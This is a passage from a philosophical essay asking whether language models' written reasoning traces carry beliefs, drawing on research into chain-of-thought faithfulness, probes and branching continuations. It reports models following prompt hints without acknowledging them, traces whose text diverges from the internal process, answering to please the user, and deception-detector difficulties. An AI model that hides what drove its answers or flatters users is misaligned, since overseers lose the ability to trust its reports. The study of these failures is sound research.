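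They found a complete set of expected steps in 65 to 93 per cent of correctly answered problems, depending on the model, if they allowed numbers from the question to fill gaps. Steps from unrelated problems turned up in only 2 to 8 per cent. They also changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded result changed accordingly. For the same Coconut model, they confirmed a full chain of steps in 67 per cent of correct answers when every check had to succeed, and in 93 per cent when one check in three was enough.

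Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that this doesn't prove the models use the decoded steps. Both methods also learn from written solutions, so a model that learned to reason in vectors from the start might be much harder to decode.

If models could reason equally well in vectors, tokens would not be necessary as vehicles. But tokens could still be the vehicles in models that write out their reasoning, just as some firms keep their accounts on paper although others use computers. So far, small models reason about as well in vectors as in tokens only in some cases. The decoded vectors often contain the same intermediate results as a written solution, which suggests that the same content can have different vehicles.

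It is less clear whether the vectors are sentences. The decoded lists contain numbers but rarely signs such as "+" or "×", so a method of this kind might recover only "30, 40, 70" from "30 + 40 = 70". The vectors may encode the relation between the numbers in some other way. If they don't, a model could reach the right answer through states that have content but lack the structure of a language of thought. Fodor could not accept such states as vehicles of belief, but most representationalists could.

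Replacing tokens with vectors doesn't give a single step beliefs, since each step still depends on others to use its result. But it does make passes harder to count, because the model doesn't sample between vector steps. We can describe these steps either as a series of passes or as one pass through a much deeper network. The vector that stands for 30 in Carmen's problem is a message from one pass to the next on the first description, and an activation inside a single pass on the second.

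## When the written reasoning and the internal process disagree

When a model reasons in words, its text can point to one conclusion while the network appears to have reached another. Suppose a model has written "391 looks prime" when a researcher interrupts it and asks for an immediate answer. The model replies that 391 is not prime, and a probe that predicts the model's answer from its activations gives the same result. If anything has a belief about 391 at this point, we have to decide whether the written sentence is better evidence of that belief than the model's reply and the probe result.

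### What each view would ascribe

An interpretationist has to find beliefs and desires that make sense of the sentence and the immediate answer together. The sentence could be a remark about appearances, since 391 looks prime even to people who know it isn't. The model could also believe that 391 is not prime and want to show the reader its working. Or the immediate answer could be a guess, and "not prime" is a reasonable one because most whole numbers around 391 are composite.

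To choose between these interpretations, the interpreter needs more behaviour from the same point in the trace. If the model can name 17 and 23 as factors, the interpreter can hardly avoid ascribing to it the belief that 391 is not prime. If its further answers are inconsistent, it may have no belief on the matter yet. The probe's result isn't behaviour, so for Dennett it matters only as a sign of what the model would do, whereas Lewis's interpreter can use it directly.

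A representationalist has to ask whether the state the probe detects means that 391 is not prime, and whether the network uses that state as a belief. If so, the belief is that 391 is not prime, whatever the written sentence suggests. A representationalist who accepts that written tokens can carry beliefs must also consider the sentence, and find out whether later passes rely on it or on the detected state. The later passes might rely on both, since believers can be inconsistent.

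The immediate answer is imperfect evidence on either view, because asking for it changes the process. Boppana, Ma and colleagues point out in *Reasoning Theater* (2026) that the model runs a few more passes before answering. It might work out that 391 is not prime only during those passes, just as one of the men in Hess's experiment might notice a girl's enlarged pupils only when asked about them.

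### Hints, shortened traces and dots

Researchers knew by 2023 that a model's reasoning trace can leave out what influenced its answer. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites Turpin and colleagues among those who found that models may rely on a hint in the prompt without acknowledging it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes a later test of this kind, in which researchers add a line such as "An expert thinks the answer is B" and count a response as faithful if the model follows the hint and mentions it in the trace.

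In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the traces instead of the prompts, using a model with 175 billion weights and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. The trace changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60 per cent of the time on a set of algebra problems. Without a trace, the model got 82 to 96 per cent of the science questions right, compared with 28 per cent of the algebra problems.

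The researchers also inserted mistakes into the reasoning trace and let the model rewrite everything after them. In one problem, 30 per cent of the imaginary Huhulians own a television, and 24 per cent of those own at least four. In the original trace, the model multiplied the two figures and got 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the trace, the model calculated 6 per cent and, since that wasn't an option, chose 4.67. The altered sentence affected the answer as we would expect from its meaning.

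The model was no more accurate with its whole trace replaced by dots than when it answered immediately. But Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that dots can help a network that has learned to use them. They trained a small model to determine whether any three strings in a list of short digit strings add up to zero in every position, ignoring tens. It failed when it had to answer immediately but got every answer right when it first produced a row of dots. On a second task, its accuracy with dots was 94 per cent.

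The dots mean nothing, but each one gives the network another position at which to calculate. The activations at one dot could hold the sum of the first two strings, and those at the next dot the sum of another pair. The final pass can then check all the dots for a pair whose sum some third string brings to zero. This works only for calculations that the network can do side by side, because a dot, unlike a written number, can't carry a result back to the first layer. These calculations were also hard to learn. Pfau and colleagues had to include worked solutions that split the problem into independent parts in the training data, because ordinary step-by-step solutions weren't enough.

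### Idle steps, unexplained effects and omitted causes

These experiments are often cited together as evidence that traces are unfaithful, but they show different things:

| Finding | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| A step has no effect | Change or remove the step and see whether the answer stays the same |
| A step has an effect that its meaning doesn't explain | Replace the step with meaningless or irrelevant text and see whether it still helps |
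| A trace omits a cause | Change something in the prompt and see whether the answer changes without the trace mentioning it |

A trace can omit a cause of the model's answer even if every step in it contributed to that answer. Suppose a prompt contains the hint that 391 is prime, and the model tries only 7 and 13 before agreeing, without mentioning the hint. The failed divisions may still have contributed to the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) proposes checking this by taking traces that omit a hint the model used, replacing them with three dots and asking for the answer again. If the answer changes, the trace contributed to the original answer despite the omission.

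Idle steps cast doubt on the claim that a trajectory draws the inference we read in its trace. For Fodor, a premise has to cause the conclusion. If the model would have answered "not prime" whatever the divisions showed, the divisions weren't its premises. The belief about 391 could still exist, but its vehicle would be some state that didn't depend on them. Interpretationists don't require a particular inner cause, but the beliefs and goals they attribute must predict what the model does. If the model is trying to find out whether 391 is prime, different division results should lead to a different answer. If they wouldn't, the model wasn't trying to find out, and it may have believed the answer all along.

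When the text affects the answer in ways its meaning doesn't explain, the problem is bigger for anyone who reads beliefs off the text. The answer might depend on every pass in the trajectory, even if the beliefs that the sentences seem to express are not the ones that guide the trajectory. A representationalist would then have to stop treating the sentences, understood in their ordinary sense, as vehicles of belief, and an interpretationist would have to find an interpretation that predicts the behaviour better.

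If the written reasoning leaves out a cause of the belief, one can still ascribe the belief under either interpretationism or representationalism. The omission shows only that the model's reasons for the belief may differ from the written ones.

### Answers that come before the reasoning ends

Boppana and colleagues come closest to testing cases where the written reasoning and the internal process disagree. They gave the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B four-option multiple-choice questions and tried to predict the final answer from each point in the trace. They compared predictions from a probe on the model's activations, from an immediate answer by the model, and from a second language model that saw only the text so far.

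On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the immediate answer were highly accurate from the start, while the second model couldn't predict the answer from the text until later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all the methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually. The researchers compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the second model's accuracy rose over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the average gap between these rates was 0.417 on the recall questions and only 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227.

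One recall question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave one option a probability of over 90 per cent before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, the probe at first favoured an answer that was right only for an older version. At step 38, the model described how the newer version differs, and its written answer and the probe's reading both changed.

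Boppana and colleagues call traces like the first one "performative", which suggests that the later steps are for show, but their measurements don't establish this. Someone who is 95 per cent sure she locked the door may still go back to check, and finding it locked will hardly change her confidence. Her check is real because it would have changed her mind if the door had been unlocked. To find out whether the model's second look at the options was real in this sense, researchers would have to alter what it found.

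Some evidence suggests that expressions of doubt in the traces reflect uncertainty in the internal process. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at 90 per cent or more throughout. Backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realizations occurred less than half as often per step in those traces as in the others. However, these expressions didn't reliably occur close to shifts in the probe's reading, so a single "wait" or "aha" is weak evidence of what happened inside the model at that moment.

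Probes that used the activations of many tokens at once worked, while simpler probes that used one token at a time did little better than chance. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the network updates its answer at certain tokens, so the activations at an arbitrary position may not encode it. This weakens the idea that each pass in a trace carries the model's current opinion. That opinion might instead be represented across the keys and values from several passes. However, simple probes may also miss content that a single pass does carry.

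In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked models for an immediate answer after every sentence of their reasoning. With the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B, the answer changed at some point in only 32 per cent of cases, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. How often the answer changed depended heavily on the task. It almost never changed when the model had to choose a software tool, but it changed in about three-quarters of cases on mathematical questions with numerical answers, even after the researchers filtered out brief changes.

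Other studies also suggest that many answers depend on what the model writes. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that models typically settle on an answer after a single pivotal step, and that later hedging and rechecking leave the answer's probability almost unchanged. In the invented trace, the pivotal step would presumably be "17 × 23 = 391". *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested two small models on school mathematics problems and found that the right answer was hardly ever available just after the first step, but became available gradually as the reasoning went on.

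When models get a question wrong, they might have been committed to the wrong answer all along. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* found that this is rare, occurring in 12.4 per cent of responses from a reasoning model and 1 to 3 per cent of those from models without reasoning training.

Conflict between the written reasoning and the internal process is therefore realistic, but mainly for questions the model can answer without much reasoning. If a model has memorized that 391 is 17 × 23, it may reach the answer "not prime" before it writes anything, and the trial divisions that follow may have no effect on that answer. With a number too large to have been memorized, the model would probably have to find a factor before reaching an answer, so the written divisions would help produce the belief.

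### Steps that barely change the answer

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of individual steps. For each step $s$, they slightly changed the numbers in it and recorded how much this changed the probability of the model's final answer. They did this once with the earlier steps as the model wrote them and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The score is the average size of the two effects:

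$$\text{score}(s)=\tfrac12\left(|\Delta_{\text{original}}|+|\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\right).$$

The first term measures whether the answer depends on the step when the steps before it are intact, and the second measures whether a correct step can still lead to the answer when the steps before it are wrong. A step counts as "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning that changing it shifts the answer's probability by at most half a percentage point on average.

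On a set of competition mathematics problems, almost 60 per cent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative by this standard, compared with about 35 per cent of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30 per cent of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Many of these steps were intermediate calculations, and some were checks on earlier work. When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and gave the model the shortened trace, it kept most of its accuracy. Deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered its accuracy.

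Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* cites this result as a reason to doubt that traces produce the answers that follow them. The experiment does not fully support that doubt, because a step can help the model find an answer without immediately raising the answer's probability. In the invented trace, the failed divisions by 7 and 13 would probably score low, since anyone who already had the line "17 × 23 = 391" could delete them without loss. But they might have led the model to try 17. The score would not reflect this, because the researchers ask for the answer immediately after the step they are testing.

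*The Last Word Often Wins* describes a related problem with tests on finished traces. A model that reads a completed trace tends to take the answer from the text instead of working through the reasoning again. If researchers change an early step but leave "So 391 is not prime" at the end, the model may copy that conclusion. That wouldn't show that the early step had no effect on the answer when the model wrote the trace. Lanham and colleagues avoided this problem when they inserted mistakes, because they had the model regenerate everything after the mistake.

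Many steps probably still have little effect, especially repeated checks after the answer is clear. Zhao and colleagues also found that they could influence whether a model used a step. They subtracted the average activations for low-scoring steps from those for high-scoring steps. Adding the difference to another step's activations could make the model rely on that step when it would otherwise have ignored it. The wording stayed the same, so whether a sentence serves as a premise depends partly on the network's internal state. A representationalist who wants to know which written sentences are in the model's "belief box" should find this useful, although a model can also calculate with a sentence it doesn't accept as true.

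### Traces that help whatever they mean

The best evidence of an effect that meaning doesn't explain comes from *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Some networks learned from the solutions alone. Others also learned to write a trace first, which listed the cells that a standard search algorithm had considered for that maze. A third group learned from the same mazes and solutions, but with each trace replaced by one from an unrelated maze.

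On new mazes of the same kind, the networks trained on solutions alone found a path 10.0 per cent of the time, compared with 79.9 per cent for those trained on correct traces and 83.3 per cent for those trained on swapped traces. On another type of maze, the networks trained on correct traces found a path 56.2 per cent of the time, and those trained on swapped traces 89.1 per cent. The networks trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace.

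Even the networks trained on correct traces sometimes reached a correct solution after an invalid trace. Further training that rewarded only correct solutions made this more common for the second type of maze. Accuracy rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, while the share of correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent.

If a swapped trace expressed the network's beliefs, the network would believe that some cells were open when they were walls in the maze it was solving. Those beliefs would predict paths through walls, but most of the paths were correct. An interpretationist should therefore reject those ascriptions and base them on the paths instead. A representationalist has to deny that, for the network, the tokens mean what they mean in the search algorithm's notation. The content might instead be in the activations, if the network works on the right maze while it writes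 about the wrong one, much as Pfau and colleagues' model calculated while producing dots. Valmeekam and colleagues studied performance and didn't look for this content in the activations.

These networks, unlike ordinary language models, had never learned English. But Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report similar results for pretrained language models that learned question answering from incorrect traces. They conclude that researchers should stop treating the text before an answer as a record of reasoning. They accept that some passages may happen to match real reasoning, but say users can't rely on this. In one of their studies, seeing a trace or a summary of it made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

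When a person says "aha", something has suddenly changed in her mind. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a model has no such internal state, and that the forward pass after "aha" differs from the one before it only by one extra token. They overlook what may have happened before the word. If the model has just written "17 × 23 = 391", its activations may now represent 391 as composite, and "aha" may be a result of that change. Such expressions are less frequent in traces where the probe's confidence was high throughout, which gives this explanation some support.

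Quanta Magazine quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who says that his company's model reasons "like a human would", while Kambhampati compares the traces to mumbling words to jog one's memory. The dispute is unlikely to end soon, partly because outsiders can't examine the best models properly. Everyone the magazine interviewed accepted that the failures of small, open models may not carry over to the newest ones, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw traces.

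### Adding behaviour or dropping the text

Interpretationists can reply that the trace is only part of the behaviour they have to explain. They can also consider what it leaves out, what the model would answer at each point, and how it responds to further questions. Suppose a model calls 391 prime only when the prompt mentions that an expert thinks so, but its trace cites only the failed divisions by 7 and 13. An interpreter who compares prompts with and without the hint can conclude that the model either trusts the expert or wants to agree with the user. To decide which, the interpreter could ask the model about a bet in which agreeing with the expert brings no advantage.

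This reply works as long as the interpreter doesn't explain away every discrepancy with another hidden desire, such as a wish to conceal. But it makes the single trajectory harder to treat as the believer, because the interpreter now relies on answers to altered prompts and to questions asked at many points, and each of these answers belongs to a different trajectory.

Representationalists can attribute beliefs based on internal states instead of the written reasoning. If an internal state represents 391 as composite and guides the answer, they can say that the model believes 391 is composite even while it writes "391 looks prime". This may be the right description on easy recall questions. But Boppana and colleagues trained their probes to predict which option the model would choose. A state that leads to option B could be a belief that B is true, a hunch, or just a readiness to write "B".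 Researchers would have to edit the state to tell which it is.

Ignoring the written reasoning is also a poor strategy for hard questions. If the model can't find a factor of a number until it has written out several divisions, the written results are among the causes of its belief. A representationalist who ignored them could identify the final state but would leave out part of the inference that led to it.

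### People who misreport their reasons

People also misreport why they think or do things. Kambhampati and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson to support the claim that people's explanations after the fact may reveal little about how they reached a conclusion. Suppose a manager turns down an applicant because of his accent but sincerely says it was because his references were weak. We would still say that she believes he is unsuitable, but is wrong about why she believes it. Her mistake gives us no reason to attribute the belief to a part of her brain rather than to her. By the same reasoning, a trace that omits a hint doesn't show that the trajectory, or a larger system, has no beliefs.

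The manager explains her decision after making it, so her explanation can't have caused it, whereas a model writes its trace before its answer and the trace can cause the answer. A closer comparison is someone who has privately decided to move house and then lists the pros and cons. She is deliberating if an unexpected item on the list could still change her mind. Otherwise, she already believed she should move when she started the list, and the list is like the idle steps in a trace.

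We can usually tell which it is from other things we know about her. She may have already phoned an estate agent, or changed her mind after making such lists before. Similarly, the manager's colleagues could look at how she treated other applicants with the same accent. A single trajectory provides little evidence of this kind, so the comparison with people is a reason to look for the believer in something that lasts longer.

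The swapped mazes are harder to match with anything people do. We would have to imagine a woman who walks through one maze while reciting directions for another, and who gets lost if she stops reciting. Reciting might help her concentrate or keep a steady pace. We would work out what she believed about the maze she was in from where she walked, and ignore the directions she recited.

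## When a trajectory's beliefs begin and how long they last

If beliefs belong only to whole trajectories, it is unclear when a belief begins, because a trajectory isn't complete until the model has written the last token of its answer. The belief that 391 is not prime might exist only from then on, or it might exist earlier, while the model is still reasoning. It might also outlast the trajectory.

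### Unfinished traces

If only completed trajectories have beliefs, then nothing believes that 391 is not prime when the model writes "17 × 23 = 391", and if the user closes the window at that point, nothing ever believes it. Whether a run has beliefs could also depend on an arbitrary setting, because researchers often limit how many tokens a model may write, and a run cut off one token before its end would have none.

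This reading also undermines the interpretationist case for trajectories. An interpreter predicts each step of the trace from what the model believes so far, so the model must have beliefs partway through. A belief that began after the last token could not explain anything in the trace. Representationalists face the same difficulty, since they require a belief to play a causal role in reasoning.

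A defender of the whole-process view could say that a completed trajectory had its beliefs all along, though we can ascribe them only afterwards. Historians can similarly say that the Thirty Years War began in 1618, when nobody could have known how long it would last. But we ascribe beliefs to explain what happens next, and the war's eventual length doesn't explain what anyone did in 1618.

Helton's requirement that beliefs be revisable is another problem for this reading, because a finished process can't revise anything. If the user points out a mistake, the model can correct it only in a new trajectory.

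More plausibly, an unfinished trajectory already has beliefs and can change them, as the one about 391 seems to. But this makes the claim that beliefs belong to the "whole" process much weaker. It still excludes passes and sentences as believers, but no longer requires the process to be complete.

The start of a trajectory also raises a puzzle, because after the first pass that produces a token, the generation so far consists of one pass. If an unfinished trajectory can have beliefs, this one apparently can too, which seems to mean that a single pass can have beliefs. One could reply that a book club that has met once isn't identical to its first meeting, because the club can meet again. This is a good reply, but the network with its text is what can continue as a club does. The reply therefore treats the trajectory as something that lasts and has dispositions, which a stretch of processing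 does not.

### A hundred endings from one half-finished trace

Suppose the model has found that neither 7 nor 13 divides 391, and researchers let it continue from there 100 times. Suppose also that it concludes in 80 runs that 391 is not prime, and in the other 20 that it is. Up to the branching point, all the runs have the same text and, apart from rounding differences, the same activations. If what the process believed at that point depended on how a run ended, it would depend on random draws that the sampler hadn't yet made.

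It is tempting to say instead that the process believed to degree 0.8 that 391 is not prime. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, define the quantity that this proposal would treat as a degree of belief:

$$p_k(a)=P(Y=a\mid Q,\,C_{1:k}).$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $C_{1:k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the trace, and $Y$ is the final answer. The formula averages over every way the model might continue the trace. They call this the model's predictive distribution over answers, but being likely to give an answer is not the same as predicting it.

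At least three kinds of system could produce the 80 to 20 split. One is fairly confident that 391 is not prime. Another is practically certain of it but sometimes slips while writing. A third has no opinion yet. It might have a 70 per cent chance of trying 17 next, after which it always answers "not prime", and otherwise guess "not prime" a third of the time:

$$0.7\times 1+0.3\times\tfrac13=0.8.$$

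An interpretationist could try to tell these systems apart by offering a bet at the branching point and asking for an immediate decision. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if 391 is not prime, and the model wants to make money. A system that is 80 per cent confident should buy the ticket for 0.70 and refuse it for 0.90. One that is practically certain should buy it at both prices. If the choices depended on the wording of the offer and not on the price, the interpreter would have no good reason to ascribe any degree of belief about whether 391 is prime. The interpreter could still say that the model believes 7 and 13 do not divide 391 and wants to find out whether 391 is prime.

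A representationalist would look for a state in the shared activations that represents 391 as composite, perhaps with some level of confidence, and that guides what the model does next. If the activations contain only the results of the two divisions and a readiness to try another number, the half-finished process has neither a belief nor a degree of belief about whether 391 is prime. The later split doesn't show which is the case.

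A rule about rational belief gives another reason to keep chances and degrees of belief apart. If someone expects new evidence to make her more confident tomorrow, she should be more confident already. Her present degree of belief $b_k$ should therefore equal the average of the degrees of belief she expects to have after the next step:

$$b_k=\mathbb{E}[b_{k+1}].$$

*Martingale Score* uses this rule to test for belief entrenchment, in which reasoning tends to strengthen whatever a model believed at the start. Beliefs can fail this test, but the shares in the branching case always pass it if the sampling settings stay the same. This is because the chance of ending with "not prime" always equals the average of the chances after each possible next sentence, weighted by how likely each sentence is, which would also be true of a machine that chose its answers by tossing coins.

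Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues estimated how likely each final answer was at successive points in a reasoning trace, using sixteen open models and four sets of mathematics and science questions. They stopped each trace every 16 tokens and sampled 16 continuations from that point. In one example, most continuations from earlier points led to the answer 12, while most from later points led to 18. They count a trace as committed from the point where one answer's share reaches 80 per cent and stays at or above that level. Traces tended to commit earlier and switch between leading answers less often for combinations of model and task with higher accuracy.

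These switches resemble changes of mind, but some may be noise. With 16 continuations, the estimate of a true share of 80 per cent has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Raising the temperature also delayed commitment, although changing this setting gives the model no evidence about the question. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues use the term "stochastic miss" for runs that end with a wrong answer while the right one still has the largest share. If the shares were degrees of belief, the model in such a run would be asserting something it thought less likely than the alternative, whereas an unlucky draw would explain the answer more simply.

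Branching is still useful for finding out what a step does. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single trace is inadequate for this, because the model could have written many others. It recommends sampling new continuations from selected points, and reports that artificial edits had small and unstable effects by comparison in decision-making tasks. Researchers need many trajectories to understand one, just as doctors need many patients to learn what a drug did for one, but this doesn't imply that the belief belongs to all of the trajectories.

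### Looking for beliefs that change along the way

In *Measuring beliefs of language models during chain of thought*, Sosis describes three experiments on whether models track and update beliefs about the answer while they reason. The experiments used Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The questions were simple arithmetic problems with three options, such as adding 10 to 50, multiplying the result by 100 and dividing by 50. No model got more than half of them right without a reasoning trace, but all except the smallest got at least 79 per cent right with one.

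In the first experiment, Sosis sampled ten new continuations after each sentence of a trace. When the original trace had reached the right answer, nearly all the continuations did too, even those from the start of the trace, except with the smallest model. When the original answer was wrong, the larger models often still reached the right answer from early sentences but usually didn't from later ones.

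Sosis then cut the traces off after each sentence, added "The answer is" and recorded the models' replies. Even 60 to 80 per cent of the way through, the models did barely better than at the start. In the third experiment, probes on the activations at single tokens were also close to chance for most of the trace. They improved only when the model calculated the final number, and by then they were detecting the answer rather than predicting it.

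Sosis found little evidence that the models anticipated their answers or updated beliefs about them. The contrast between the experiments is more informative than this null result alone, because a model could be almost certain to arrive at 120 in the example and still give no sign of believing that the answer was 120. A high share of continuations reaching the same answer is therefore compatible with the model having no belief about it.

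The null result also doesn't show that the models believed nothing while reasoning, since they could have believed that 50 + 10 = 60 without having any view about the final answer. Sosis looked only for beliefs about which option was right, and a model working forwards through an easy calculation doesn't need such a belief until the end.

There are other reasons for caution, most of which Sosis acknowledges. The models were small and had no reasoning training. The probes learned to predict the final answer at every token, which is the wrong target if a model's belief changes along the way. In one variant, the probes mostly learned the models' bias towards certain answer letters, although the results had seemed to show the models' opinions starting in two groups and coming together. The smallest model chose option C on 74 per cent of questions when it answered without a reasoning trace.

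Later results suggest that Sosis's null result doesn't generalize. Boppana and colleagues used probes that combined the activations of many tokens, and could often read a large model's answer early in the trace. On the recall questions, the probe for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, was accurate almost from the beginning, whereas the probe for a version with 1.5 billion weights started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. Boppana and colleagues' single-token probes also failed, so Sosis's null result may partly reflect the type of probe.

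It is less clear whether the models change their minds before writing about it. On the recall questions, DeepSeek-R1's written reconsiderations were about twice as frequent in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's reading as in other stretches. With GPT-OSS, the written reconsiderations tended to come before the shift. These patterns changed considerably when the researchers used a different window or threshold. If the writing sometimes comes first, it may help form the new belief as well as report it.

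Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues (2025), in *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also interrupted models partway through logical problems, but asked them how confident they were in an answer. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* objects that a model could recognize that it is being audited and report a plausible level of confidence regardless of its internal state. This is a reason to compare such reports with probe results, although a probe trained to predict answers doesn't directly detect confidence either.

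Other work has looked at how much of its future reasoning a model represents. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that activations generally gave limited information about later tokens. A method for predicting the next eight tokens was less accurate for tokens further ahead, especially on questions that depended on factual knowledge. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, by Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, uses controlled arithmetic tasks to argue that models work out their answers during the trace. Neither result is evidence against beliefs in unfinished trajectories, since someone can believe that 13 doesn't divide 391 without knowing which number she will try next.

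Some evidence suggests that models also represent paths they don't take. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites work by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues in which activations preserved information about correct continuations that the model didn't use. The paper cautions that the model may have worked out these alternatives or only encoded facts from which they follow, or that the decoder may have learned to reconstruct them. So a probe that found both "prime" and "not prime" at the branching point would not show that the model was weighing one against the other.

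### Answers that change with the wording

Beliefs also have to be stable enough to explain behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein regard the stability of a model's output as the crucial question about its dispositions to act. Suppose a model answers "no" to "Is 391 prime?" and "yes" to "391 is prime, isn't it?" in separate sessions. If small changes in wording reverse its answers, we can predict very little by ascribing one belief to it.

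One reply they consider is that each session is a separate agent. The two answers are then like two people disagreeing, so neither agent contradicts itself. A belief can last as long as the session but no longer. The reply doesn't help if both answers come up in the same session, and it can make inconsistency too easy to excuse. It also works only if each agent's further answers fit together. If those answers change with the wording too, dividing the model into more agents only hides the inconsistency.

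They also reply that what a model says may differ from what it believes. The system behind both sessions might believe throughout that 391 is not prime and say "yes" only to please the user, in which case the belief could last across sessions. To support this reply, researchers would have to find conditions under which the model stops flattering the user, and show that it then gives the same answer however the question is worded.

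Research on lie detection for AI makes it harder to assume that a model has a stable belief behind its varying answers. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, report that prompts can sometimes appear to change what a model believes. This complicates testing a detector, which requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. If researchers prompt a model to contradict what it said in a neutral context, they can't assume the new statement is deceptive, because it may reflect a changed belief.

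Suppose a prompt says that a respected table of primes includes 391, and the model then calls 391 prime. The model might be lying, playing along with the prompt or trusting the table. Smith and colleagues recommend varying the situation to see what the behaviour depends on. One could do the same with a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. If the dog whines even when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. They add that the beliefs of current models may in the worst case be underdetermined. If prompts change beliefs this easily, many beliefs last only as long as the context that supports them.

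Helton's requirement helps distinguish such changes from ordinary revision. A state that changes whenever the wording does may still not respond to evidence. Trusting a table of primes is a response to evidence, though the evidence is misleading in this case. Rewording "Is 391 prime?" as "391 is prime, isn't it?" gives at most a hint about what the user thinks.

Models don't always update well, even within one conversation. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* tracked the probability that Qwen3 models gave to the right answer during games of Twenty Questions. The models updated poorly, even when the researchers controlled for question quality, but further training enabled them to update coherently. If they couldn't do this before that training, Helton's requirement would count against ascribing to them beliefs about the hidden answer. It wouldn't count against every belief they might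 have, since the ability to update may vary from task to task.

The requirement also affects how long a belief lasts. If a user gives good evidence that a country has moved its capital, the model may accept this for the rest of the conversation but name the old capital in the next one. The system in the first conversation has revised its belief, but the model across conversations can't do so until developers change its weights or give it some other lasting memory.

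### What lasts through a conversation

Chalmers approaches the question of duration by asking what we talk to when we talk to a language model. According to Congdon's summary, he considers four candidates:

- The model, such as GPT-4o. Its weights are only numbers, and they can't compute anything until some hardware runs them.
- A hardware instance, the particular machinery that runs the model. One machine serves many users at once, and a conversation can move between machines without the user noticing.
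- A virtual instance, a single running copy of the model that different machines sustain over time. The provider can switch to another model during a conversation, which doesn't seem to destroy whatever the user was talking to.
- A thread, a series of instances linked by a shared conversational history. Chalmers prefers this candidate.

He calls the link between the parts of a thread the successor relation. One instance is the successor of another if the software passes it the earlier instance's conversational history, including the latest input and output, as context. A thread is a series of short periods, each the successor of the one before, in which an instance processes one step of the conversation. He compares the successor relation to memory, and is sympathetic to the view that a person's identity over time also depends more on psychological connections than on a particular body.

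A trajectory corresponds roughly to one of these steps, so the thread can outlast it. When the user asks about 393 after the answer about 391, the same thread continues and still has the earlier result. Chalmers ascribes only quasi-beliefs to threads, so his argument doesn't establish that they believe anything. But if something in the conversation has beliefs, the thread is a good candidate for what keeps them from one answer to the next.

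Birch's objection that different machines may process different steps is less serious for a thread, because Chalmers doesn't identify a thread with any machine. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares a thread to an online shopping cart. Computers around the world may implement the cart, but it is still one real cart that keeps its contents. This comparison answers the worry about hardware, but persistence isn't enough for belief, since a cart can persist without believing anything.

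Congdon discusses GPT-5, which can send one message to a fast model and the next to a slower reasoning model. He counts these as two threads in one conversation. On Chalmers's definition they seem to be a single thread, because the history passes from the first model to the second. The thread's beliefs may still change at the switch. For example, if the fast model would call 391 composite and the slower one would ignore the earlier result, the thread loses the belief that 391 is composite.

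Congdon also imagines a user who abruptly tells a chatbot to act as a Python interpreter and output only code. He suggests that this interrupts the chatbot's psychological continuity. The instruction changes what the chatbot says, but the result about 391 is still in the context. If the user later withdraws the instruction and the chatbot can use the result without working it out again, the belief plausibly lasted through the interruption.

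Branching is harder to account for if the believer is a thread. Suppose researchers continue one half-finished trace 100 times, and 80 of the continuations conclude that 391 is not prime. We could say that a single thread splits, or that 100 threads shared their early part. Either way, no branch continues the original more than any other does, and the believer at the branching point might have up to 100 later selves. This makes believers awkward to count, but we can still say what each branch believes and what they believed before they separated.

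Some beliefs can end before the thread does. Suppose the software deletes the reasoning trace once the model has answered and keeps only "No, 391 is not prime" in the conversation. The system can still use that conclusion in its next answer, but it may have lost the result that dividing 391 by 13 leaves a remainder of 1. It could work out the remainder again, but recalculating it isn't the same as having kept the belief. The beliefs about failed divisors would then end with the trajectory, while the belief that 391 is not prime would continue.
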